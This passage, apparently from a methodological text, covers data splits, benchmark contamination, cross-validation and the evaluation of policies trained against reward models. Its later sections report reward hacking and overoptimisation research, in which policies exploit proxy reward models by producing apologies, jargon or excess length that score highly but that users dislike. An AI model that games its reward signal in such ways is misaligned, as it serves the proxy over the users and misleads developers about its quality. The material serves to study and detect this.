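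Splitting PRISM by user leaves the same 21 models on both sides, so a preference predictor can still benefit from recognizing which model wrote a response. This is harmless if the claim concerns only those models, because knowing that one of them usually writes better answers does help predict preferences. But it can inflate a score that is meant to apply to new models. It is also useless for training a policy, because every response then comes from the same model. This is one reason why accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't show that a trained policy is good.

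To support a claim about responses from new models, the developer has to split the data by which model wrote each response. The developer holds out some models, trains only on pairs that don't include them, and tests on pairs that do, keeping different versions of one model on the same side of the split. If PRISM's 21 models had been paired equally often, holding out four would leave 65% of the pairs for training. Another 32% would include one held-out model, and only 3% would include two.

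### Later months and other sources

To support a claim about performance in later months, the developer trains on feedback from before a cut-off date and tests on feedback from after it. Conversations that span the date are assigned entirely to one side or dropped. Deleting every repeated question from this test set would be a mistake, because next month's customers will repeat many of this month's questions. Reporting the score with and without the repeats shows how much it depends on familiar questions.

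Many public preference collections combine several source datasets, each with its own prompts, models and labelling method. Holding out an entire source supports the claim that a result carries over to data that other people collected. A random split across the sources can miss serious faults. *RM-R1* (2025) reports an example from the Skywork Reward Preference collection, where one source, which supplied about 30% of the pairs, consistently had a particular formatting marker in the rejected responses but not in the preferred ones. A reward model could get all these pairs right by detecting the marker, including those in a random test set. *RM-R1* dropped the source from its training data.

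One outside source may not be enough, because different tests can favour different training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares public preference datasets on seven benchmarks. On RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, a dataset called Infinity-Preference scored 88.1 and a set of votes from Chatbot Arena scored 75.0. On a test of agreement with human preferences, the votes scored higher, at 67.1 compared with 62.8 for Infinity-Preference.

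### Overlap between public datasets

Holding out a source also fails if its prompts are already in the training data. *Tulu 3* (2024), which presents an openly documented family of language models, checked public training datasets for overlap with its planned evaluation benchmarks. It looked for shared 8-grams, which are runs of eight consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words). A benchmark question counted as overlapping if more than half of its tokens lay in 8-grams that it shared with a single training example. A dataset counted as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark.

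Some of the overlaps were large. Evol CodeAlpaca, a dataset of programming exercises, overlapped with 70.7% of the coding benchmark HumanEval. LMSys Chat 1M, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, overlapped with 46.5% of AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following. The developers warn that records of real chatbot use are especially likely to contain benchmark questions. They removed some datasets completely and deleted the matching examples from others, including 11.3% of one set of mathematics problems.

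Most of these datasets contain prompts and conversations without preference labels, but the prompts in preference datasets often come from such collections. Most of HelpSteer2's prompts, for example, came from ShareGPT, a collection of shared chatbot conversations that overlapped with 19.2% of AlpacaEval.

Benchmark prompts can also enter preference data through the model that generates it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, learned from the RewardBench team that about 5,000 prompts in their collection might overlap with the benchmark. A language model had written these prompts, and the RewardBench team suspected that its training data included the originals. Larger collections had the same problem, and one with about 700,000 pairs contained 15,349 matching prompts.

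Liu and colleagues deleted the matches from the affected source and retrained their two reward models. The new averages on RewardBench were 0.5 and 0.6 points higher, although contamination should have inflated the original scores. The researchers suggest that many of the deleted pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with the benchmark's. Pairs with matching prompts can have different responses or labels, so training on them may not reveal the benchmark's answers. Chance differences between training runs could also explain changes this small.

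The cleaning was also incomplete. It cut the number of matching training prompts by 92%, from 5,402 to 445, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match somewhere in the collection fell only from 673 to 460.

N-gram matching can't find every overlap. It catches copies, including mathematics problems in which only the numbers have changed, but it misses reworded questions. "How do I return a kettle that arrived broken?" and "My new kettle was smashed in the post, can I get a refund?" have no long run of words in common, though a help desk would treat them as the same question. It also misses translations and, when the search is for 8-grams, any prompt with fewer than eight tokens. The Tulu 3 developers compared only prompts, because people often regenerate the responses in training datasets. For preference data, such a check would miss a response that appears on both sides of the split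 under different prompts. It also can't detect whether the two sides share raters or response-writing models.

Embeddings can in principle find paraphrases, but the Tulu 3 developers found it hard to tell a true paraphrase from another question on the same subject. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes the training of medical language models, uses a compromise. Its developers flag any training example that shares an 8-gram with a benchmark prompt, then align the two texts and delete the example if they are similar enough. This catches light rewording only if at least eight consecutive tokens are unchanged. *Optimsyn* (2026) uses exact matching, 5-grams and embeddings side by side.

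Every method also needs a cut-off, and *DataComp-LM* (2024) notes that none is clearly correct. Counting a test example as contaminated when 20% of its tokens match may flag many clean examples, while requiring 80% may miss contaminated ones. Developers must also decide which parts of a benchmark to check. *Olmo 3* (2025) searched for matches with every part of each benchmark, including the training parts, because it used some of those for evaluation.

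Writing or collecting new prompts avoids much of this difficulty. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues drew about 70% of their 1,865 prompts from unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. They also used the Tulu 3 tool to check that no prompt overlapped with any of twenty widely used benchmarks.

Reward models scored about 20 points lower on Malik and colleagues' new benchmark than on the original RewardBench. Verhoeven and colleagues cite this work as evidence that accuracy falls when evaluators filter out prompts similar to the training data, but the drop has other likely causes. The original test offers two responses and the new one usually offers four, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. A model that wins each two-way comparison 90% of the time would pick the best of four only 73% of the time if its three comparisons were independent, a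 fall of 17 points without any contamination. Malik and colleagues also chose harder tasks.

A comparison between groups of models gives better evidence that developers had overfitted to the old benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed more closely for models they had trained themselves than for other developers' models. They suggest that outside developers may have tuned their models to the original RewardBench, although outside models also differ from one another in more ways. Similarly, Liu and colleagues raised their larger model's RewardBench score to 96.8 by filtering their data further, but they could not tell whether the model had improved or overfitted.

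The new prompts also provide a second test of the cleaned Skywork data. On the original benchmark, cleaning raised the larger model's score from 93.8 to 94.3. On RewardBench 2, the cleaned version scored 75.3 and the original version 75.8, so the apparent benefit of cleaning did not carry over.

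## Cross-validation when ratings are scarce

A team can't tune on the ratings it sets aside for testing. If the help desk holds out 100 of its 400 questions, it loses a quarter of its tuning feedback and still gets a score with a standard error of 4.6 points. Cross-validation eases this trade-off. The team tunes the assistant several times, each time on a different part of the data, and tests each version only on the part it left out.

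### Repeating every step in every fold

In k-fold cross-validation, the team divides its questions into k equal groups, called folds. With five folds of 80 questions, it works like this:

1. It sets one fold aside and writes a prompt using only the marks on the other 320 questions.
2. It runs the assistant with that prompt on the 80 held-out questions, and the raters mark the new answers.
3. It does the same for each of the other four folds, starting from the original prompt every time.
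4. It averages the five scores.

This takes five prompts and 400 new marks. The old marks can't serve as test scores because they were given to the old prompt's answers.

The design works only if, within each fold, the team repeats every step that uses ratings. These steps include writing the prompt, choosing its example answers, setting the confidence threshold below which the assistant hands a customer to a person, and dropping any rater whose marks look careless. Steps that don't use ratings can be done once, on all the data. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), for example, computed fixed descriptions of its prompts before fitting anything, but filled in missing values and fitted its predictors using only the training folds.

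Suppose the team instead reads all 400 marks, writes one prompt and then runs five-fold cross-validation on it. The prompt is the same in every fold, so the average of the five scores is the prompt's score on all 400 questions, the same ones used to write it. As the textbook chapter *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains, cross-validation cannot measure the effect of a selection step that happens outside it. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) describe how researchers who picked the most informative genes from all their samples, then cross-validated only the later steps, got error rates close to zero on data with no real pattern.

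A small step left outside the folds is easier to overlook. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) used five-fold cross-validation on 400 prompts to train a classifier that saves computation with little loss of accuracy. The model that scored each prompt had not been trained on it. But the researchers then chose the classifier's threshold using the pooled scores and reported results from the same pool. They acknowledge that this makes the results mildly optimistic, especially since their rule picks the threshold where accuracy only just meets the target.

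This discipline is harder to maintain when people write the prompts. An automatic prompt optimiser can be reset before each fold, but someone who has read a complaint about a smashed kettle will still remember it when that complaint is in the held-out fold. To cross-validate handwritten prompts properly, the help desk would need five writers, each having seen only a different set of 320 questions.

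### An inner loop to choose and an outer loop to score

If the team cross-validates 20 ways of writing a prompt and reports the best average, luck again tends to inflate the reported score. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the prompt in an inner loop and scoring that choice in an outer one. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (2014) traces the idea to the statistician Mervyn Stone, who called it "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice".

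The candidates have to be recipes that the team can follow again in each fold, such as 20 settings of a prompt optimiser, because a finished prompt would carry information from one fold to another. For the help desk the steps are:

1. Set aside one outer fold of 80 questions.
2. Divide the other 320 into four inner folds of 80. With each recipe, write a prompt from three inner folds and have raters mark its answers on the fourth, until every inner fold has had its turn.
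3. Pick the recipe with the best average, and use it to write one prompt from all 320 questions.
4. Have raters mark that prompt's answers to the 80 outer questions.
5. Repeat all this for the other four outer folds and average the five outer scores.

Step 2 takes 20 × 320, or 6,400 marks, for each outer fold. The whole evaluation needs 32,400 marks and 405 prompts. The team must then run the inner loop once more on all 400 questions to get an assistant it can release. With five folds, this adds 8,000 marks and 101 prompts. Each of the ten raters originally marked 40 answers and would have to mark about 4,000 more.

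Replacing the inner loop with a single split reduces the number of marks needed. In each outer fold, the team writes 20 prompts from 240 questions, chooses among them on another 80, and scores the winner on the 80 held out. This keeps the help desk's original three-to-one division and takes 8,400 marks in total, still 84 times as many as marking the released prompt's answers to 100 fresh questions.

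Varma and Simon measured how far cross-validation underestimates error without the outer loop. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples in two classes and 6,000 random measurements per sample. The classes did not differ, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and recorded the cross-validated error rate of the best settings. It averaged 37.8% for one kind and 41.7% for the other, and on more than a fifth of the datasets it was over 20 points too low.

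When Varma and Simon added an outer loop for the first kind of classifier, the error estimate rose to 54.2%. They attribute the extra 4.2 points to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but a smaller training set can't raise the error above 50% when there is nothing to learn. A more likely cause is that they left out one sample at a time. The left-out sample's class then had 19 training examples and the other class had 20, which could tilt the classifier towards the wrong answer. On data with a real difference between the classes, the nested estimate was 35.3% and the true error was 32.0%.

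The bias is usually smaller on real problems with few settings to tune. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tested a classifier with two settings on 13 standard datasets. Choosing the settings once on all the data before running ten-fold cross-validation made the error look lower on every dataset, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. The largest gap was on a breast cancer dataset, where the error appeared to be 26.28% instead of 27.47%. Such gaps matter because they are often as large as the differences between competing methods.

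Cawley and Talbot also examined a popular shortcut: tuning on the first five random divisions of the data and using the median settings for the rest. Three classifiers performed about equally when the researchers tuned each one separately in every division. When they used the shortcut for only one classifier, it appeared significantly better than the other two. The bias persisted in a simulation that reused no test data, because the median of five tuning runs varies less than the single run a user would rely on. A help desk that tunes in two folds and copies the result to the others would overstate its assistant's performance in the same way.

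*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found no such inflation when it compared nested and ordinary cross-validation on two language models. The scores differed by 0.005 on one model and by 0.026 in the opposite direction on the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But there was little selection to inflate the ordinary score, because the study searched only ten values of one setting and took that score from a fixed value instead of the best of the ten.

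### Cross-validating a language model pipeline

Cross-validation takes much less work when a team can check answers against a key. In *No Fixed Configuration Is Best*, Kirlik, Zheng and Sriram (2026) tuned a language model pipeline that matches the columns of one database to those of another. Its settings include how many candidate columns to keep and how much description to show the model. Because the correct matches are known, they could run each setting once per task, store the outputs, and cross-validate using the stored results.

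Kirlik and colleagues held out whole groups of related tasks, such as tasks with the same target database. On 35 tasks, tuning for accuracy raised the share of correct first answers from 76.4% to 79.3% and made the pipeline 18% more expensive to run. Tuning for both accuracy and cost raised the share to 76.8% and cut the original cost by 32%. The gains are modest, and a less careful split might well have made them look bigger. They also warn that reusing a stored output in many folds adds no independent evidence.

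The help desk could use this method if it had a fixed list of 20 prompts, written before anyone saw the marks. Raters would mark each prompt's answer to each of the 400 questions once, for a total of 8,000 marks, and every fold would reuse those marks. In each fold, the team would pick the prompt with the best score on 320 questions and record that prompt's score on the other 80.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) argues that nested cross-validation offers less for prompts than for trained models, because a fixed prompt gives the same answers in every fold. That is true, but nested cross-validation still removes the inflation that comes from reporting the score of the best-scoring prompt, which would be about 4.3 points here if the prompts were equally good. It can't remove the bias from prompts that the team wrote after reading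 the marks.

### Holding out questions, raters or both

Random folds leak in the same ways as a random split, so cross-validation also needs grouped folds, which keep related items together. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* put all prompts with the same intent in one fold. Cross-validation is poorly suited to testing claims about later months, because it lets the team tune on June's feedback and test on May's.

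To test a claim about new raters, evaluators split the data by rater, much as Verhoeven and colleagues split theirs by user. In leave-one-rater-out cross-validation, each rater's data form one fold. The help desk writes a prompt from nine raters' marks, then has the tenth rater mark the new answers to that rater's 40 questions. It does this ten times, leaving out a different rater each time. Each round also holds out the questions belonging to that rater.

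When several raters have marked the same questions, a crossed design holds out both raters and questions. A single split leaves little to test on, but rotating it covers every combination of rater and question. If all ten raters had marked all 400 questions, the team could divide the questions into five folds and the raters into five pairs, which gives 25 combinations. For each one, the team would tune on marks that involve neither the held-out questions nor the held-out pair, then have that pair mark new answers to the held-out questions. This requires 25 rounds of tuning instead of five, each with less feedback.

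Some datasets can be split by both task and worker without discarding any ratings. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) split 45,796 ratings that workers had given to AI responses to workplace tasks into a training set of 36,649, a validation set of 4,646 and a test set of 4,501, with no task or worker in more than one set. These numbers add up to the full total, so no ratings were dropped to keep the sets separate. The same occupations and response-writing models appear in all three sets, so the test results only support claims about new tasks and workers within those occupations.

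But a crossed split doesn't protect a test set from repeated use. Lyu and Thompson had inspected their test set results many times, so they treat those results as exploratory. For one main finding, they fixed the direction and size of the expected effect in advance, then checked it on the validation set.

### What the score describes

Five-fold cross-validation gives the help desk five prompts and an average score, but the help desk releases a sixth prompt, written from all 400 questions. No held-out questions remain to test it. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (2003) states that the cross-validated error rate applies to the algorithm for building models, not to any specific model.

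The average therefore estimates how well the team's tuning procedure works when it uses 320 questions instead of 400. More feedback usually helps, so the estimate is slightly pessimistic. Using more folds reduces this effect but requires more tuning. In nested cross-validation, tuning may select different recipes in different outer folds, and the final score is an average over all of them.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show that a procedure's average error can be a poor guide to the particular model it produces. They proved that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error among datasets with the same inputs. Datasets that happen to produce a better model therefore don't tend to get a lower cross-validated error. A researcher would learn as much about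 the model at hand by cross-validating another dataset with the same inputs and newly drawn outcomes.

The proof doesn't cover prompts, and in simulations with other kinds of model, Bates and colleagues found a weak link between the two errors. The same caution still makes practical sense for prompts, because one careless sentence in the sixth prompt, such as a wrong refund deadline, could spoil hundreds of answers without affecting the other five prompts' scores. *Estimating misclassification error* (2012) advises against using cross-validation at all to estimate the error of one trained classifier.

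The procedure's average is the right quantity for judging whether an optimiser is worth buying, or which of two ways of using feedback works better. But to tell customers how often the new assistant gives an acceptable answer, the team needs to test that assistant.

### How uncertain the score is

With 400 independent marks and an approval rate of 70%, the standard error would be 2.3 points. The real uncertainty is larger, partly because the folds are not independent. Any two of the five training sets share 240 of their 320 questions, so one misleading batch of marks can damage several prompts.

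Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 features and calculated the usual 90% confidence intervals from cross-validation. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time. Earlier work had proved that no formula can give an unbiased estimate of this uncertainty from one run of cross-validation.

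Bates and colleagues' method is also called nested cross-validation, but its inner loop is used only to produce a cross-validated score, not to choose anything. The researchers compare that score with the error on the outer fold and use the typical gap to set the width of the interval. With ten folds and 200 random divisions, their algorithm trains a model 20,000 times, which no help desk could do with human marks. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) looks for ways to speed up the method even for regression models.

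A less demanding option is to repeat ordinary cross-validation with new random folds. *Estimating misclassification error* recommends 10 to 30 repeats. This averages out the luck of any one split, but it adds no new questions or raters. It also doesn't account for selection. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that if you pick a winner in each of many splits, a standard interval around the average doesn't allow for that choice.

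Ratings also cluster by rater, and for a small team this may be the larger problem. A strict rater gives low marks all day, so the fortieth mark from that person says less than the first mark from someone new. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in marks that comes from differences between raters. If each rater gives m marks, the variance of the average grows by the design effect:

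$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 40 marks per rater and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1, or 4.9. The 400 marks then carry as much information as about 82 independent marks (400 / 4.9). The standard error rises from 2.3 points to 5.1. With only ten raters, a 95% interval is about 11 points either way, compared with 4.5 points under the simple calculation.

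More marks from the same raters barely help. Doubling the marks to 80 per rater raises the effective total from 82 to 90, and no number of marks from these raters could raise it above 100. Spreading the original 400 marks over 40 raters would raise it to about 210.

The intraclass correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, but the team can check it roughly if they assigned the questions to raters at random. The ten raters' approval rates would typically differ from the average by about 7 percentage points if all raters were equally strict, and by about 16 if the correlation were 0.1.

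Strictness matters less when the same raters score both the old and the new prompt, since a harsh rater lowers both scores. The team should then calculate the difference between each rater's scores for the two prompts and base the interval on the spread of those ten differences. Raters may still disagree about which prompt is better, and only adding more raters can reduce the uncertainty this causes.

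### When a sealed test set is better

With a sealed test set, which nobody opens until tuning is over, a team can score the exact configuration it will release. This works for handwritten prompts, and raters have to mark only one or two sets of answers. Cross-validation makes more sense when a program does the tuning, checking an answer takes little effort, and the data are too few to divide into separate tuning and test sets. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026), for example, used five outer and five inner folds to choose among many automatic pipelines on limited survey data.

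Prompt researchers often choose the sealed set for budget reasons. *BT-APE* (2026), which presents an automatic prompt optimiser, calls cross-validation the textbook method but uses a single three-way split and scores the final prompt once on the test part. The researchers used the savings to cover more datasets and models. To check that their results did not depend on a lucky split, they repeated a representative experiment with several random seeds and found variation about a tenth as large as the reported effects.

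*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* suggests using 10–20% of the labelled data to write prompts, 40–60% to choose among them and 20–30% for the final test. It also tells researchers to stop editing prompts once they have seen the comparison results.

In two of the attempts at prompt optimisation reported in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, the new prompt scored five to seven points better on the 20 consultations used for acceptance, but the gain disappeared on a sealed set of 47 held-out consultations. The researchers had measured the old prompts on the sealed set before the search began, so they had to open it only once more, at the end. They also adopted a rule to save a new prompt only if it beat the old one on that set.

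For the help desk, I would choose the sealed set. If the team reserves 100 questions and each of the ten raters marks ten answers, the design effect at the same intraclass correlation is 1.9 and the standard error is about 6 points. Splitting the same 100 marks evenly among 50 raters would lower the standard error to about 5 points.

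## Testing a model trained against a reward model

A policy that developers train to score highly on a reward model needs its own test. A sealed set of preference pairs can show how well the reward model predicts people's choices, but users see the policy's answers, most of which did not exist when the raters did their work.

### From preference pairs to a policy

A reward model gives each response a single number. To train one on preference pairs, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

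$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss over all M pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{w,i} - r_{l,i})}}$$

Here $r_{w,i}$ is the score of the response that the person preferred in pair i, and $r_{l,i}$ is the score of the other response. A pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the preferred response leads by one point, and 1.31 if it trails by one point. Adding ten points to every score would not change the sum, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores from the same reward model.

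Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to earn high scores after subtracting the penalty in Ziegler and colleagues' formula. Averaged over the policy's own responses, this penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model.

Developers can also use a reward model without training a policy. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes n responses and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The usual formula for the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

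The divergence penalty is sometimes too weak to matter. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) multiplied the divergence by only 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty took less than 0.1 points off the reward, and the researchers thought they might not need it.

### Why held-out accuracy says little about the policy

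Suppose that one answer in 1,000 from the help desk's assistant is a grovelling apology, which customers dislike but the reward model scores above everything else. About two in 1,000 held-out pairs will contain such an answer, so the fault lowers the reward model's measured accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. If the team uses the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, it will pick an apology 1.6% of the time. If the team uses it to pick the best of 1,000, it will pick one 63% of the time. A fault that barely affects test accuracy can therefore appear in most of the output, because optimisation favours answers that the reward model overrates.

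*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy kept producing apologies because they received inflated rewards, and the training run collapsed.

The held-out pairs and the trained policy's answers come from different distributions of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that predicting well on the first doesn't guarantee predicting well on the second. Bai and colleagues found that their final preference model (their name for a reward model) predicted 74% of choices between responses from their original assistant, but only 67% of choices between responses from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Part of this drop probably arose because the later responses were better, and good responses are harder to tell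 apart.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimising a policy against it. They trained ten reward models on the same data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each in turn as the true standard and optimised policies against the other nine. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the real improvement it produced was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

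Wen and colleagues tried testing the reward model on responses from the model that developers plan to train, but this helped little. The correlation rose slightly for reinforcement learning, to 0.65, but fell to 0.64 for best-of-n. This may be because the starting model's responses still differ from those of the trained policy. Collecting more responses per prompt helped more.

Other experiments show the same weakness in standard benchmarks. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same starting policy against each of two reward models with comparable benchmark accuracy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy's performance collapsed on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues trained language models against several reward models and collected public votes on the results. Among the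 top reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench tended to produce less popular language models.

Low accuracy can still identify a bad reward model. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores roughly predicted policy quality among low-scoring reward models, but that reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had started from a different base model than the policy or trained on different prompts, and no score for the reward model alone could reveal either mismatch.

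Part of the problem is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors don't harm training and a few even help. It proposes versions of accuracy that account for the harm each error does. These usually predict the policy's performance better, though the correlation can still be weak.

### Overfitting and overoptimisation

A reward model overfits when it memorises its training pairs and then does worse on held-out ones. Overoptimisation happens when continued tuning raises the score being optimised while real quality stalls or falls. Lambert explains in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that the policy in this case has become better at earning reward, including on validation data, but the reward no longer tracks what users want. Testing the reward model on held-out pairs can reveal overfitting, but overoptimisation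 can occur even when accuracy on those pairs is good.

Scoring a policy's answers to new prompts with the same reward model used to train it is not an independent test. The new prompts avoid data reuse, but this is still measure reuse, because developers trained the policy solely to raise that score.

### Two reward models from one dataset

Bai and colleagues looked for overoptimisation by splitting their preference data in half and training a separate preference model on each half. They trained policies against one (the train model) and scored them throughout training with the other (the test model). The full dataset held about 140,000 comparisons, and the policies ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

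The two scores agreed closely at first. In the main run, after about 150,000 training samples, the train model began to score the policy higher than the test model did. The researchers concluded that the policy had begun to exploit peculiarities of the train model. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones.

The test is fairly inexpensive because it needs no new labels. Each preference model trains on only half the data, but according to Bai and colleagues' fit for helpfulness data, halving the dataset lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Developers should keep related pairs in the same half, for the same reasons as in any other split.

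The gap between the scores reveals only the errors that the two models do not share. If both overrate apologies, both scores will rise as the policy apologises more. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the two models might have "correlated robustness failures" and did not treat the results as conclusive. Their two preference models were similar in design and were trained on halves of the same data collection. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of that data, so both halves probably included choices by many of the same people.

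Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, show how serious shared errors can be. They examined four reward models of different sizes, all trained on the Skywork preference collection. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The models disagreed with the human majority in about 39% of cases across the features, and in over 50% for jargon and vagueness. A second reward model trained on that collection might well have given high scores to a policy that had drifted into jargon.

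Bai and colleagues described a more rigorous check, in which people compare snapshots of the policy saved during training. Crowdworkers chatted with two snapshots at once and chose between their responses at every turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. They could also convert preference model scores into Elo, since a one-point difference in score corresponds to 174 Elo points. The crowdworkers' choices showed that the policies improved, but by significantly less than the preference model had predicted.

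Some of this shortfall came from differences in the conversations being judged rather than from overoptimisation. The preference model had scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written, whereas the crowdworkers' conversations contained the tested policies' own earlier replies. When the researchers ran the preference model on the crowdworkers' conversations, a significant part of the gap disappeared. People and the reward model should therefore judge the same conversations, or a change of material will look like a failure of the reward model.

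### A gold model in place of people

Collecting human comparisons at dozens of points in many training runs would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing people with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers held out 10% of these and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

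The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and later fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend partly on the proxy's size and training data. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the selected responses are no better than the starting model's. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

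They distinguished two main causes. The first is noise in the proxy, which works like the luck that picked the help desk's winning prompt. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the gold score rises by only a fraction of any rise in the proxy score:

$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

Noise of this kind makes real progress slower than it looks but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attributed the actual decline mainly to the second cause, that optimisation moves responses outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better within that range, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped being useful.

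The KL penalty did not prevent any of this. It made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run earlier would have, but it did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings. They also found weak evidence for held-out tests, because proxies with equal loss on held-out pairs seemed to withstand optimisation about equally well. But all of their proxies belonged to one model family and learned from one gold model, so held-out loss may be a less reliable guide when developers choose among more varied reward models.

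With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models were hardly better than guessing. Beyond that, more data improved the gold score, but the researchers could not find a simple formula for the relationship.

### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Aouad and colleagues proposed such a formula in September 2026. In their model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons and a divergence budget K, which limits how far the policy may move. The average improvement in true quality, Δ, then has a ceiling:

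$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Ignoring constants, the gain grows with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. If the budget is the smaller, the developer has data to spare and could let the policy move further. If log M is the smaller, the policy has already used what the comparisons can teach, and moving further adds risk without raising the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the budget in step with log M.

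Adding data brings improvement slowly because of the logarithm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

The proof of the ceiling has two halves. The first concerns the budget. The starting policy picks responses without knowing their quality, so the quality of its pick is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution. A standard inequality limits how much any average can change when one distribution moves a divergence of K away from another. For a normal distribution it gives, for every positive number t,

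$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when t is √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the developer knows nothing about the quality of any others. Even with perfect knowledge of the compared responses, the developer could do no better than pick the best relevant one. About 2pM of them are relevant, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log 2pM). The help desk's false improvement of 8.5 points came from the same kind of maximum, but here the candidates differ in real quality rather than by luck.

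Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to the ceiling. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and ranks every response. For each prompt, the policy takes a random group of the relevant responses, as large as its budget allows, and picks the highest-ranked one. When K and the amount of relevant data are both large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. If the labels are noisy, ranking responses by their share of wins works almost as well once there are enough responses.

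The assumption of independence is a serious simplification. It means that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair, whereas developers train reward models because they generalise to new responses. The proof therefore can't explain why the formula should hold for real reward models, and the evidence for it is largely experimental.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model labelled up to 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. For many values of n, they used the proxy to pick the best of n responses and calculated the average gold score of its picks. They recorded the highest average across all values of n.

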